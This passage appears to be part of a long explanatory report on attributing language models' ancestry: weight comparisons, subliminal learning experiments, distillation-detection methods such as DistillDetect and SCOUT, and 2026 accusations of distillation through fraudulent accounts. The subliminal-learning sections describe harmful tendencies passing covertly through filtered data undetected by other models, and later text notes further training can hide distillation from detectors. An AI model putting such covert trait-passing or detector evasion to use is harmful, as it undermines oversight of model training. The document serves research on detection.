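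Zhang included Pangu Pro MoE in a comparison of 25 models and listed it under "models of unclear origin". The result appears only as a shade in a chart, and the text doesn't discuss it. *modelDNA* says that no neutral party could rerun HonestAGI's numbers during the dispute. Both companies had published their weights, so access to them was not the obstacle.

Zhu and colleagues' matching test could also compare the attention weights alone, as it did for StripedHyena and Mistral, if those parts have the same dimensions in both models. If Huawei continued training from Qwen2.5-14B without disguising the result, the individual weights should still line up, as Llemma's did with Llama 2's, unless 13 trillion tokens of training had erased the alignment. If Huawei trained Pangu from scratch, the weights should line up no better than chance, however similar the curves are. The curves justify suspicion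 but can't settle the matter, because they reduce 14 billion weights to 192 numbers.

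## Subliminal learning: which traits pass from teacher to student

Comparing two models' weights can rule out copying, but not distillation, in which a student model learns from a teacher model's answers. To look for signs of distillation, an investigator needs to know which of the teacher's traits a student acquires. *Subliminal Learning* (Cloud, Le et al., 2025) found that a student can acquire traits its training text doesn't appear to contain, such as a love of owls learned from lists of numbers. But this happened mainly when teacher and student started from the same model.

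### A love of owls in lists of numbers

The teacher in the basic experiment is an ordinary language model instructed to love owls. The researchers ask it to continue short lists of numbers and discard any reply that contains anything but numbers. In *Slow Decay and Silenced Expression* (Vo, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026), this filter removed 23–38% of the replies, and each student trained on 10,000 of the rest. The student is a fresh copy of the original model, without the instruction. After fine-tuning on the numbers, it often names the owl as its favourite animal.

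Cloud and colleagues got similar results with computer code and written reasoning, and with teachers that had harmful tendencies instead of a favourite animal. VentureBeat reports that other models failed to detect the traits in the data when asked to. *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods* (2026) later found that harmful tendencies also passed through ordinary replies that had been strictly filtered.

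Three of the original researchers co-wrote a follow-up, *Beyond Owls* (Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues, 2026). The team trained a version of Qwen to count letters in lists of words. This teacher then answered 11,000 everyday requests, none about counting or spelling. Training a second copy of Qwen on these answers raised its letter-counting accuracy from 27.3% to 44.1%. A control student trained on the original Qwen's answers to the same requests scored 26.6%. When the researchers fine-tuned only the attention layers of both teacher and student, the student reached 59.8%.

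They also gave the Qwen teacher's answers to Nemotron, a model with a different origin. It scored 9.5% on letter counting, against 9.3% for its control. Nemotron could learn the task, since direct training raised its score to 80.9%, but it learned nothing about it from Qwen's unrelated answers. Cloud and colleagues had seen the same lack of transfer between OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and a Qwen model.

### One small step from the same weights

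Cloud and colleagues proved a theorem that helps explain this pattern. If teacher and student start with the same weights, one small training step on any of the teacher's outputs moves the student towards the teacher or at right angles to that direction, never away.

Madl (2026), in *Channel Location Constrains the Auditability of Subliminal Learning*, gives the first-order mathematics. Let θ₀ be the shared starting weights and Δ_T the change that gave the teacher its trait. For an input x, let J(x) be the table that lists how much each output changes when each weight changes slightly. The teacher's outputs then differ from the student's by about J(x)Δ_T. If the student takes one step of size η to reduce the squared difference, its weights change by

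Δ_S ≈ η × average of J(x)ᵀJ(x)Δ_T

Multiplying both sides by Δ_T shows how far this step points in the teacher's direction:

Δ_S · Δ_T ≈ η × average of |J(x)Δ_T|² ≥ 0

The right-hand side is an average of squares, so it can't be negative. It is zero only if the teacher's change has no effect on its outputs for these inputs.

Suppose the teacher acquired its trait in one small step that reduced some error L, such as a measure of how far the model is from preferring owls. Its change was Δ_T = −η_T∇L(θ₀), where ∇L points in the direction in which L rises fastest. The student's step changes L by about ∇L(θ₀) · Δ_S, which equals −(Δ_S · Δ_T)/η_T and so is zero or negative. If it is negative, the student moves towards preferring owls, even if every x is a list of numbers.

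The proof assumes identical starting weights, very small steps, and a student that learns by matching the teacher's outputs. Both models have the same J only because they start with the same weights. In a student with different weights, the weight change that made the teacher prefer owls would have an unrelated effect, because hidden units in the same position do different things in the two models.

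Real training takes many steps, which the theorem doesn't cover. *Sustained Gradient Alignment Mediates Subliminal Learning in a Multi-Step Setting* (Kitkana and Arora, 2026) tested training over many steps by repeating an experiment from the original paper, using a small network that recognises handwritten digits. The network has ten outputs for the digits and three spare ones. The teacher learned from labelled digits using only the ten. The student started from the same weights as the teacher, saw only random noise, and learned to match the teacher's three spare outputs. It then recognised 55% of digits on average over 100 runs, compared with 10% for guessing.

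The student's steps pointed only slightly in the direction that improves digit recognition. The cosine similarity averaged 0.0075 and was positive in 78% of steps. When the researchers removed this component from every step where it was positive, accuracy fell to 10%, although the student matched the spare outputs as well as before.

### How numbers can carry a preference

In language models, a few tokens seem to carry most of the signal. Schrodi and colleagues found that transfer depends on "divergence tokens", where teachers with different preferences would write different next tokens. *Subliminal Learning as Trait-Direction Drift* (2026) measured how much an owl preference changed the probability of each token in a teacher's reply. On average, five tokens accounted for 67% of the total change.

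*Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (Blank, Bhatia and colleagues, 2026) explains how the student turns those tokens into a preference. A steering vector is a fixed list of numbers that researchers add to a model's internal activity to push it towards some behaviour. Telling the teacher to love cats has much the same effect as adding such a vector, which also slightly alters the numbers the teacher writes. In learning to reproduce those numbers, the student acquires a similar vector and, with it, the preference for cats. When the researchers cancelled the vector inside the teacher, nearly all the transfer disappeared.

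This account also explains why some traits don't transfer. Four of the 16 animals had vectors that couldn't change Qwen's stated favourite, and none of those four preferences passed to a student. The vectors' side effects on numbers also differ between models. Adding an animal or emotion vector to OLMo made it worse at predicting the numbers Qwen wrote under the same influence.

A single vector doesn't fully explain what the student learns, however. Dubiński and colleagues tuned one specifically for letter counting, and it produced no correct answers when the count was above ten, the highest count in the teacher's training. Their best student answered 11.1% of those questions correctly.

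### Transfer between different base models

The theorem shows that a shared start is enough for some transfer, but it doesn't show that one is necessary. *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (Tang, Anand and Paulo, 2026) found transfer without a shared start, using small models whose initialisation and training data could be varied separately. For each kind of pair, the table gives the proportion of students that preferred the teacher's animal more strongly than every control student did. The last column gives the median gain in probability among those students, in percentage points.

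| Teacher and student | Students above every control | Median gain |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia, same model | 97% | 35.3 |
| Pythia, same initialisation, different data order | 47% | 6.0 |
| Pythia, different initialisation, same data order | 16% | 1.9 |
| Pythia, both different | 19% | 0.8 |
| OLMo, same model | 86% | 9.6 |
| OLMo, same initialisation, different text | 37% | 2.1 |
| OLMo, different initialisation, same text | 48% | 3.4 |
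| OLMo, both different | 37% | 2.5 |
| One Pythia and one OLMo | 14% | 2.5 |

Traits also passed between different models, but usually much more weakly. In Pythia, the strongest cases often came after long training that also damaged the student's command of language. Sharing only an initialisation helped in Pythia but not in OLMo, so sharing a trained base model seems to matter most.

Some of the weaker transfer may come from associations between numbers and animals that different models learn from similar text. Tang and colleagues made artificial lists that matched the teacher's only in how often each number appeared. These lists preserved 40–92% of the transfer between copies of the same model in Pythia, but only 5–36% in OLMo. Cloud and colleagues had found that shuffling the numbers across replies removed most of the effect in GPT-4.1 nano. *Base Models Can Detect Hidden Intentions that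 Prompted Classifiers Miss* (2026) reports that Qwen and OLMo base models can also detect hidden intentions in each other's text, and suggests similar training data as the reason, which would make this another case of convergence.

The advantage of a shared base disappeared when students learned from the teacher's probabilities for every possible next token. With this training, a preference for bears passed from teacher to student in 26 of 30 pairs of different models. But these probabilities include the teacher's higher probability for "bear", even if the word never appears in the text. In a related experiment with a smaller Pythia teacher and a larger student, almost no transfer remained once the researchers excluded animal names from the comparison.

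Ordinary prose can also carry a preference from one model family to another. Feng, Springer and colleagues (2026) agree with earlier researchers who attribute this to faint hints that survive filtering (*Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning*). They found only weak transfer between different base models with lists of numbers.

### Traits that transfer without showing

Transfer is unreliable even between copies of the same model. *Subliminal Steering* (2026) tested the standard method on four models and found a meaningful effect in one. In *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) trained a Qwen student that mentioned wolves in 50% of its answers about favourite animals with its usual opening instruction, but in 13% without it, close to the 9% of an untrained Qwen.

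Transfer also depends on the fine-tuning method. LoRA trains a small add-on to the weights instead of changing all of them. Nief and colleagues found that transfer vanished when they trained all the weights, and concluded that LoRA causes transfer. Feng and colleagues dispute this because other ways of limiting the changes to a model also strengthened transfer. With 25,800 lists from a teacher that favored cats, a student named the cat 87% of the time after training with the smallest add-on (the lowest rank), but only 3% after training all its weights. Transfer through full training needed far more data, though Tang and colleagues did achieve it in a small Pythia model.

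A trait can also remain inside a model that no longer shows it. Vo and colleagues passed an owl preference through ten generations, each a fresh copy of Qwen trained on numbers generated by the previous one. The share of answers mentioning owls fell from 100% in the teacher to 56% in the first student and 21% in the tenth. When the researchers removed the usual opening instruction, the tenth generation never mentioned owls, but its internal activity still shifted in the direction associated with owls on every prompt. In *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities*, Amjith, Hamidieh and colleagues (2026) could likewise identify the hidden trait of nearly every student from its weights alone.

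### Inherited traits and learned traits

A copied model starts with everything in its parent's weights, including habits nobody chose or noticed. A student distilled from a teacher with a different base model learns mainly what its training text expresses. If the teacher gives the wrong year for an obscure treaty, the student is likely to learn that mistake only if the treaty comes up in the training data.

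Suppose a teacher has ten odd habits that don't appear in the text it produces for a student, and 1% of unrelated models have each habit. Suppose also that a fine-tuned copy keeps each habit with probability 90%, while a distilled student with a different base acquires each with probability 3%. If a suspect model has none of the ten, each missing habit multiplies the odds that it is a copy rather than an unrelated model by 0.10/0.99. If the habits are independent, all ten reduce those odds to about one ten-billionth of what they were. The odds that it is a distilled student rather than an unrelated model fall by less than a fifth, because each missing habit multiplies them by 0.97/0.99.

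As with tumours that separated early, the absence of a teacher's odd traits from a student is therefore weak evidence against distillation. Their presence would suggest copied weights, or distillation between two models with the same base. To detect distillation, investigators have to look for traits that appear in the teacher's text, as methods for identifying a teacher do. Alternatively, the developer can plant a detectable signal in the teacher's answers beforehand, as *Asking Back* (2026) proposes.

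### Transmission as a test of ancestry

Because hidden traits pass best between models with the same base, transmission could be a test of shared ancestry. An investigator could instruct the suspect model to prefer owls, collect lists of numbers from it, and fine-tune the alleged parent and several unrelated models on those lists. If only the alleged parent came to prefer owls, that would be evidence that the suspect's weights descend from the parent's. The test would need only the suspect's answers, so it could work on a commercial model whose weights are secret. Rearranging the suspect's hidden units wouldn't defeat the test.

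Nobody appears to have published a test for common ancestry based on rare shared traits. The closest work uses other evidence of ancestry. *Transformers Are Born Biased* (2026), for example, reports that a model's random initialisation leaves a pattern in its behaviour that survives training.

Tang and colleagues' results suggest roughly how well a transmission test might work. In Pythia, about 48% of students with the same base as their teacher gained more than 35 points, compared with fewer than 1% when both initialisation and data order differed. A gain of that size would therefore multiply the odds of a shared base by about 50 or more. This estimate comes from very small models and a deliberately wide range of training settings, so it may not apply to a commercial model.

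A real suspect would also have had further training after separating from its parent, which might weaken the effect, though Blank and colleagues found that steering vectors still helped to predict numbers across two differently trained versions of OLMo 3. A failed transmission would be only weak evidence against shared ancestry, since many traits don't pass even between identical copies. A positive result would need controls with similar training data, because Tang and colleagues occasionally saw gains as high as 61 points between separately initialised Pythia models.

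## DeepSeek-R1 and its students: naming the teacher from a model's outputs

Subliminal learning works poorly between models of different origin, so most evidence of distillation has to come from habits that are visible in the teacher's text. To test whether a method can recognise those habits, researchers need students whose teacher is known. The Chinese company DeepSeek published six, which it made by training versions of Alibaba's Qwen and Meta's Llama models on text from its own DeepSeek-R1. R1 is a reasoning model, which writes out a long chain of reasoning before it answers. On one set of questions, its replies averaged about 5,100 words, of which the final answers made up fewer than 300.

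Most methods start with a list of candidate teachers and try to identify which one wrote the text that the student learned from. *Knowledge Distillation Detection for Open-weights Models* (Shi, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) had already taken this approach with models that classify or generate images. The investigator doesn't have to decide how much resemblance is enough, because these methods pick the closest candidate. But they pick one even if the true teacher isn't on the list.

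### Comparing a student with its earlier self

A student may predict one candidate's text well simply because that text is easy to predict. DistillDetect, the method that Rawat, Chen and colleagues (2026) present in *Reference-Based Distillation Detection in LLMs*, corrects for this with a reference model, an earlier version of the student, ideally from before the distillation. The investigator collects each candidate's replies to the same questions and gives every reply a score:

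score = ℓ_R − ℓ_S

Here ℓ_S is the average negative log probability the student gives to the reply's tokens, and ℓ_R is the same average for the reference, which is the student's earlier version. The score is positive if the student predicts the reply better than the reference does.

Suppose the student typically gives the tokens of candidate A's replies a probability of 0.55, and the reference gives them 0.50. A's score is log(0.55/0.50), or about 0.095. If both give candidate B's tokens a probability of 0.80, B's score is 0. The student predicts B's text better than A's, but it improves on the reference only for A's text, which points to A as the teacher.

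To test the method, Rawat and colleagues fine-tuned four small models on replies from three teachers: OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B, Meta's Llama 3.3 70B and Alibaba's Qwen3-8B. Each student trained on about 1,000 replies from one teacher to questions from one of two sets, OpenMathInstruct or s1, which gave 24 combinations. They kept the 19 students that had improved at mathematics and tested each on the question set it had not trained on. They also included Google's Gemma 3 27B as a fourth candidate teacher, although it had taught none of the students.

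DistillDetect identified the right teacher for all 19 students. Raw likelihood, which leaves out the reference, was right for only two, fewer than the five or so expected from guessing. Another common measure, which adjusts the likelihood for how well the text compresses, was right for all seven of Llama's students and none of the other twelve, the same result as choosing Llama every time.

In one experiment, the method ranked the correct teacher first after the student had trained on only 32 replies. It also identified R1, from ten candidates, as the teacher of all six of DeepSeek's students and of s1.1-32B, which other researchers had trained on R1's text.

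However, the method needed R1's reasoning. When Rawat and colleagues used only R1's final answers, it named R1 for none of the seven. Many commercial models show only their answers or a summary of their reasoning, so an outsider can't collect the text the method needs.

Instructions that change the teacher's style also make it harder to identify. When Llama had written its replies in an unusual format that the investigator didn't know about, DistillDetect identified Llama as the teacher of two of four students. This rose to three when the candidate teachers were first shown a few of the student's own replies.

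### What 200 questions can prove

For each student, Rawat and colleagues also counted the questions on which the true teacher scored highest. If all four candidates were equally likely to score highest on each question, the true teacher would do so on about a quarter of them. The p-values under that assumption ranged from about 10⁻⁷¹ to 10⁻¹²¹. The smallest is (1/4)²⁰⁰, the probability that the true teacher would score highest on all 200 questions by chance.

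Random ranking isn't a realistic alternative, though, because a student whose style resembles one candidate's will favour that candidate on most questions, even if it never trained on that candidate's text. Asking 200 questions measures this preference precisely but doesn't provide 200 independent pieces of evidence, just as sequencing one mutation 200 times doesn't reveal 200 mutations. If an unrelated student were equally likely to prefer any of ten candidates, R1's first place would multiply the odds that R1 was the teacher by about ten, however small the p-value.

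The results across students are better evidence that the method works. The chance of guessing the right one of four candidates 19 times in a row is about one in 275 billion. But the students had only three teachers between them, so they weren't fully independent tests.

### The unusual characters of o1 and o3

The tumour test gets most of its power from rare mutations. OpenAI's reasoning models o1 and o3 use characters outside ASCII unusually often, a trait nearly equivalent to a rare mutation. ASCII is a basic code of 128 characters that covers unaccented letters, digits and common punctuation, but not characters such as the bullet (•).

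To see whether students inherit this habit, Rawat and colleagues took o1's replies to 100 mathematics questions and made a second copy of each. In the copy, a six-character code replaced every non-ASCII character, so • became \u2022. They then measured how much lower the DistillDetect score was for the copy:

Δ = score of the original − score of the copy

A student that has learned to expect o1's characters should have a positive Δ.

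The habit survived distillation. Four students, each trained on o1's replies to 1,000 questions, had gaps between 0.057 and 0.073. Nine control models, which probably never learned from o1 or o3, had gaps between −0.073 and 0.037. Three of the controls, all from Google's Gemma 3 family, had gaps significantly above zero, so judging by p-values alone would have linked them to o1.

A threshold of 0.05 separates the students from the controls, but with only nine controls, up to about 28% of unrelated models could exceed it. If every o1 student exceeds it, crossing the threshold may multiply the odds that a model is an o1 student by as little as 3.5.

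Some published models had much larger gaps. DeepSeek-R1's was 0.94, about 13 times the largest gap among o1's own students. This difference is probably due more to the reference than to o1, because R1's reference was a small, much older DeepSeek model. The choice of reference also made a large difference for GPT-OSS-120B, whose gap was 0.83 with the very old GPT-2 XL as the reference but 0.32 with its smaller sibling GPT-OSS-20B. All the controls had fairly recent references from their own families, so they don't show how large a gap an unrelated modern model would have with a very old reference.

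Even this trait doesn't fit the tumour test directly, because Δ measures a change in frequency, not whether a particular character is present. Certain phrases would fit better, because an investigator could record each one as present or absent. All 200 replies from Llama 3.3 70B that Rawat and colleagues checked contained headings such as "## Step 2", and a third of Claude 3.5 Sonnet's contained "Let's solve this step by step". The investigator would also need each phrase's rate in other models. Numbered step headings, for example, are also typical of one of Alibaba's large Qwen3 models, so a match on them wouldn't point to Llama alone.

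### Patterns of parts of speech

That finding about Qwen3 comes from *Retrospective Distillation Attribution via Normalized Response Similarity* (Jang, Kim and colleagues, 2026). Its method, SCOUT, needs only text, not probabilities or an earlier version of the student. SCOUT labels each word in the first 2,000 characters of a reply with its part of speech, keeps the punctuation, and counts every sequence of three to five labels. For example, "Let me start" becomes verb, pronoun, verb, a pattern Qwen3-8B uses often. GPT-OSS-120B tends to drop subjects and articles, as in "Need third".

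SCOUT averages these counts over all the questions to get a profile of each candidate. It then discards the 15% of patterns whose rates vary least between candidates, relative to their averages. For each question i, it computes the distance δᵢ between the student's reply and a candidate's profile as one minus their cosine similarity.

Some candidates have an ordinary style that is close to everyone's, so a small distance to them means little. SCOUT therefore uses the other candidates as a reference panel. It calculates μᵢ, the average distance of their replies to the same profile on the same question, and σ, the standard deviation of all these distances. The final score is

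Z = average of (δᵢ − μᵢ) / σ

and the candidate with the lowest Z wins.

Suppose a student's average distance is 0.30 from candidate A and 0.34 from candidate B. The other candidates average 0.32 from A and 0.44 from B, and σ is 0.05 for both. Z is then −0.4 for A and −2.0 for B. SCOUT identifies B as the teacher because the student is unusually close to B, even though the student is closer to A.

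The correction serves the same purpose as the marginal rates in the tumour test, but frequent patterns have the most influence, as they do in PhyloLM. The patterns also can't be sorted into matches and private traits, since nearly every model sometimes writes "let me" and only the frequency differs. The evidence comes from many small differences in frequency, which tend to occur together because they belong to one style. Multiplying their likelihood ratios as if they were independent mutations would greatly exaggerate the strength of the evidence.

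An experiment by Jang and colleagues shows that students take these habits from their teachers. The researchers had all three teachers write replies with the same generation settings, trained new students, and measured how far each student had moved towards its own teacher compared with the other candidates. In 17 cases, students differed only in their teacher, so the teachers' names could be swapped among them in 15,552 ways. The true arrangement gave a higher average than any other, so the p-value is 1/15,552, or about 0.00006. This is much larger than 10⁻¹²¹, but it is easier to trust because the shuffling treats each student as one observation.

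### Twelve later descendants of R1's students

Developers often train a distilled model further before releasing it, which could hide the teacher's habits. Jang and colleagues therefore collected twelve public models that other groups had made from two of R1's students. Ten had been trained further with reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good results, but with no more of R1's text. The other two had been trained on more of R1's text. The table shows how many of the twelve each method attributed to R1, again from ten candidates. DistillDetect appears twice, once with the model from before the distillation as its reference and once with R1's student.

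| Questions | SCOUT | DistillDetect, reference from before distillation | DistillDetect, R1's student as reference |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenMathInstruct (mathematics) | 12 | 12 | 3 |
| s1 (mathematics) | 12 | 12 | 3 |
| OASST1 (conversation) | 12 | 0 | 2 |
| Dolly (conversation) | 12 | 4 | 2 |

The last column uses the wrong reference, R1's student, which had already acquired R1's habits. Comparing a descendant with it reveals only what changed afterwards. An outsider who doesn't know when the distillation took place can easily make this mistake.

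DistillDetect also failed on conversation, even with the right reference. The original models specialised in mathematics, so later training may have made them better at predicting ordinary prose, whoever wrote it. Asking more questions made the results worse, which suggests a consistent bias.

SCOUT's perfect score is weaker evidence than it appears, because R1 was the right answer for all twelve descendants. A method that always output "R1" would have scored as well. The two original models provided a check against this, and SCOUT correctly did not assign them to R1. The descendants also came from only two of R1's students, so they are closer to two independent tests than to twelve.

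The results on conversation also depend on how many patterns SCOUT discards. On OASST1, it named R1 as the teacher of all twelve descendants when it discarded 10% or 15% of patterns, but of five at 5% and only one at 0% or 25%. Jang and colleagues used 15% throughout and describe the range from 10% to 15% as stable. The percentage discarded made no difference on the mathematics questions.

### When to name nobody

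In a real case the true teacher may be missing from the list of candidates, so a method needs a rule for abstaining. Both methods measure the gap between the best and second-best candidates, since a true teacher should stand out. They name a candidate only if it ranks first on two sets of questions and the gap is significantly above a threshold on both. The threshold comes from students whose teachers are known.

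A threshold that suits one group of students may not suit another. With the threshold that worked best for the 19 controlled students, DistillDetect made the right decision in 65 of 76 tests on those students, but in only 15 of 28 tests on s1.1-32B and DeepSeek's six students. When Rawat and colleagues set the threshold for each of these seven models using the other six, DistillDetect identified R1 as the teacher of six of them, and it named no teacher when they removed R1 from the list.

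The table shows how both rules performed on controlled students. The last two columns count the students for which a rule named a wrong candidate after the researchers removed the true teacher. A teacher is "familiar" if the researchers used some of its other students to set the threshold, and "new" if they used none. Jang and colleagues repeated the DistillDetect test with their own students and added 19 students trained on conversations.

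| Method | Students | Right teacher named | Wrong candidate, familiar teacher | Wrong candidate, new teacher |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DistillDetect, original test | Mathematics | 13 of 19 | 0 of 19 | 5 of 19 |
| DistillDetect, repeated test | Mathematics | 11 of 19 | 3 of 19 | 10 of 19 |
| SCOUT | Mathematics | 18 of 19 | 0 of 19 | 0 of 19 |
| DistillDetect, repeated test | Conversation | 13 of 19 | 5 of 19 | 12 of 19 |
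| SCOUT | Conversation | 15 of 19 | 0 of 19 | 0 of 19 |

In the original test of DistillDetect, all six missed students had learned from Llama 3.3 70B, the one teacher that doesn't write out its reasoning. With a new teacher, the rule named a teacher for 13 of 19 students when the true teacher was on the list and for 5 of 19 when it wasn't. Naming a teacher therefore multiplies the odds that the true one is on the list by only about 2.6. In the repeated test on conversation, these two rates were almost the same, so naming a teacher would have been almost no evidence that the true one was on the list.

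SCOUT named no wrong candidates, but with only 19 students, its true error rate could still be as high as 15%. At that rate, a result on mathematics might multiply the odds that the named candidate is the teacher by only about 6.5. Avoiding errors also depends on discarding the right share of patterns. With 25% discarded, SCOUT named a wrong candidate for 13 of the 19 mathematics students when the teacher was familiar and for all 19 when it was new.

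Every student in the table had a teacher, even if that teacher was missing from the list. The results therefore don't show how often either rule would name a teacher for a model that had never learned from another. Jang and colleagues also didn't test the abstention rule on the twelve descendants, for which SCOUT had to name a model.

### Likelihoods for whole families of models

In *Who's Behind the Text?*, Ko, Lee and colleagues (2026) present ATLAS, a method for determining which family of models a text resembles. They adapted one small language model separately to text from GPT, Claude and Gemini. A family's score is how much better its adapted version predicts a text than the unadapted model does. ATLAS compares each score with the usual score for text from Mistral and Llama models, which are outside the three families, and assigns the text to the family with the most unusual result.

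Ko and colleagues tested six published students whose developers had named a teacher from one of the three families. The method assigned the largest share of each student's texts, from 63% to 94%, to the named teacher's family. The two students of GPT had different base models, so the method wasn't just detecting the base model.

Ko and colleagues then tested models with no reported teacher. ATLAS assigned 94% of the texts from MiniMax-M2.7 Turbo to Claude, and 85% of those from each of Kimi-K2.6 and GLM-5.2. It assigned 91% of DeepSeek-V4-Pro's texts and 92% of Grok-4.7's to GPT. These shares are as high as those of the known students, but Ko and colleagues describe them only as resemblance, because ATLAS has to assign each text to one of three families.

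The share of texts that no family explains better than the unadapted model gives some idea of how often a model resembles a family by chance. That share was at most 30% for the known students and at most 1.5% for the models with no reported teacher. For two comparison models, Falcon3-7B and Granite-3.0-8B, it was 68% and 75%. But two small models can't show how often a large, recent model would resemble GPT or Claude without having learned from either.

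The resemblance to Claude needs particular caution because it may partly be a resemblance to recent models in general. In a separate test with five families, ATLAS was trained on text from an old version of each and tested on newer ones. It wrongly assigned 33% of the newer Gemini texts and 14% of the newer GPT texts to Claude. When the subject matter was also new, the figures rose to 53% and 24%.

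### Expert routing

Li, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Leave It to the Experts*, used a less obvious trait. They recorded which experts a mixture-of-experts model, such as Huawei's Pangu Pro MoE, uses for each subject and which ones it tends to use together. Experts are numbered arbitrarily, so they compared two models under the numbering that matched best.

They trained nine pairs of students on different subjects. Only one student in each pair learned from R1, and the method had to identify which one. They reported 94% accuracy, but this is an average over four subject areas of unequal size. The method was right for eight of the nine pairs. Random guessing would do at least that well about 2% of the time. A simpler classifier based on writing style was right for seven.

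Li and colleagues treated R1 as a model whose internal activity they couldn't see, so they trained a smaller mixture of experts to imitate its replies to 280 questions and examined the imitation's routing instead. When they also trained an imitation of each student, they correctly picked the one that had learned from R1 in all nine pairs. The routing patterns in this version come entirely from the models' text, so they are another way of measuring style, not evidence that R1's own routing passed to its students. Because every pair included one student that had learned from R1, the experiment also gives no false positive rate for a model considered alone.

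### Candidates that learned from each other

R1's students write like R1, so including them as candidate teachers can make R1 harder to identify. Jang and colleagues ran SCOUT on DeepSeek's six students and s1.1-32B, and it identified R1 as the teacher of all seven. When they repeated each test with the other six models added as candidates, SCOUT identified R1 for only one of the seven. Similarly, using a related model as a control can hide a parent in a test of weight descent.

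Calibration causes part of the problem. R1's students are close to R1, so adding them lowers the average distance to R1's profile and makes any one model's closeness to it look less unusual. But this can't be the main cause, because correct answers also fell from seven to one when the distance was uncalibrated. DistillDetect still identified R1 as the teacher for six of the seven, because its reference from before the distillation shows what changed.

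The same difficulty arises when nobody knows which candidates learned from which. Rawat and colleagues applied DistillDetect to three models whose teachers, if any, are unknown, and called the results preliminary. One author works at OpenAI, which was among the companies that supported the work.

The result for Alibaba's QwQ-32B is the easiest to interpret, because it can be compared with a closely related preview version. The preview came out in November 2024, R1 in January 2025 and QwQ-32B in March. R1 had the highest score on both sets of questions, well ahead of the next candidate. Alibaba may therefore have trained QwQ-32B on R1's text, directly or through another model that had learned from it.

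Other kinds of training can also make a model more like R1. In SCOUT's measurements on OpenMathInstruct, seven of the twelve descendants were more clearly identifiable as R1's than the students they came from. Only two of the twelve had received more of R1's text, so at least five became more identifiable without it. On the s1 questions, only three of the twelve were more identifiable than the students they came from. These models had all learned from R1 earlier, so they aren't a perfect comparison for QwQ-32B. A better control would be a reasoning model that had similar reinforcement learning but had never been trained on R1's text.

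For DeepSeek-R1 itself, o1 and the QwQ preview ranked near the top. The reference was again the small, older DeepSeek model, which differs from R1 in many ways besides a possible teacher. The large Unicode gap has the same weakness. Together, the two results justify looking further, but little more.

The results for GPT-OSS show how a ranking can mislead when a teacher's full reasoning is unavailable. With GPT-2 XL as the reference, R1 and the QwQ preview ranked highest as candidate teachers, and o1 ranked low. o1 is a plausible teacher because OpenAI made both models, but outsiders can't see its full reasoning. If GPT-OSS learned from that hidden reasoning, the method would favour whichever visible candidate most resembled it. R1 and the QwQ preview may also have learned from o1, in which case their high ranks would reflect o1's influence.

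A language model can learn from several others, which may also have learned from each other, so no single tree can represent those relationships. Tumours don't create this kind of confusion, because each cell comes from one parent cell and the tumours that grow from a founding cell form a tree.

### Several teachers, one after another

Both methods assume that a student has one teacher, but some developers use several. The instruction data for Dream-7B included replies from both GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and Jang and colleagues found that the model moved towards both. But they knew which teachers to look for, and SCOUT's ordinary rule would have named at most one. Rawat and colleagues also leave open which model their method would name, if either, when one model writes the training text and another rewrites it.

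Later training can replace one teacher's habits with another's. Jang and colleagues trained controlled students a second time, on 800 replies from a new teacher, in 36 combinations. SCOUT identified the new teacher in 29 combinations after 80 of those replies (10%), and in all 36 after 200 (25%).

A separate test of 18 combinations left the new teacher off the list of candidates to see whether SCOUT could still recognise the old one. It always could early in the second round, but by the end of the round's 1,000 replies it was right in only six of the 18, no better than guessing among the three remaining candidates. A developer could therefore hide distillation from SCOUT by training the model further on another model's text. This does not necessarily make the model worse. When the second teacher was at least as strong as the first, median accuracy on two mathematics tests rose by about 14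 percentage points.

Unlike an inherited mutation, a habit of style can disappear after a few hundred examples. Jang and colleagues give a general limit on what any test can then recover. If two possible training histories are equally likely beforehand, an investigator who sees only the model's current replies can tell them apart with an accuracy of at most

(1 + V)/2

where V is the total variation distance, which is 0 if the two histories would lead to exactly the same distribution of replies and 1 if the replies could never overlap. If V is 0.2, no method can be right more than 60% of the time, however many candidates it has or however well it is calibrated.

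## The 2026 distillation accusations and the evidence offered for them

A company that sells access to a language model can look for signs of distillation in its customer records, without examining the suspected student model. Most of the public evidence from 2026 comes from such records. Anthropic and three US security agencies published detailed claims about which Chinese companies had sent requests to American models, how many they had sent, and why, but much less about the models that supposedly learned from the replies.

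### Who sent the requests

Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, made its first accusation on 23 February 2026. According to its *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), three Chinese companies used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. MiniMax accounted for over 13 million, Moonshot for over 3.4 million and DeepSeek for over 150,000. Anthropic doesn't sell access to Claude in China, so the companies went through resellers.

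Anthropic linked the accounts to the companies through internet addresses, the technical details attached to each request, and in some cases reports from other providers. DeepSeek's accounts shared payment methods and sent traffic in a coordinated pattern, and Anthropic traced them to specific researchers. Some details in Moonshot's requests matched the public profiles of its senior staff. The timing of MiniMax's requests fitted its published product plans, and when Anthropic released a new model, MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to it within 24 hours.

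None of this evidence comes from the accused models. In MiniMax's case none could have, because Anthropic detected the campaign before MiniMax released the model it was training.

Anthropic inferred the purpose of the requests from their content and number. It is unusual for hundreds of coordinated accounts to send tens of thousands of variations of an ordinary request, such as asking Claude to act as an expert data analyst. DeepSeek also asked Claude to write out the reasoning that might have led to a finished answer, which is hard to explain except as a way to produce training text.

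A company that compares or tests models also sends many repetitive requests, so the error rate of this kind of detection matters. The only published error rate is for blocking individual requests, not for attributing thousands of accounts to a named company. Anthropic said in October that its safeguards could block fewer than 0.1% of harmless requests, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Agencies Accuse Six Chinese AI Firms of Model Distillation* (2026). Attribution is harder because resellers mix their customers' traffic. Anthropic found that some accounts in a pool used by Alibaba had also carried requests from DeepSeek and Xiaomi.

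### Seven companies in September

That finding comes from Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), published in September, which accuses seven Chinese companies of distillation. It gives the number of exchanges for five of them, but the totals cover periods of very different lengths. The last column of the table shows each total divided by the length of its period.

| Company | Exchanges | Period in 2026 | Average per day |
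|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | over 151 million | May to July | 1.6 million |
| Moonshot | over 23 million | May to July | 250,000 |
| DeepSeek | over 12.1 million | 14 days in July | 860,000 |
| Zhipu (Z.ai) | over 3.4 million | 17 days in June and July | 200,000 |
| Xiaomi | over 400,000 | 20 days in March and April | 20,000 |

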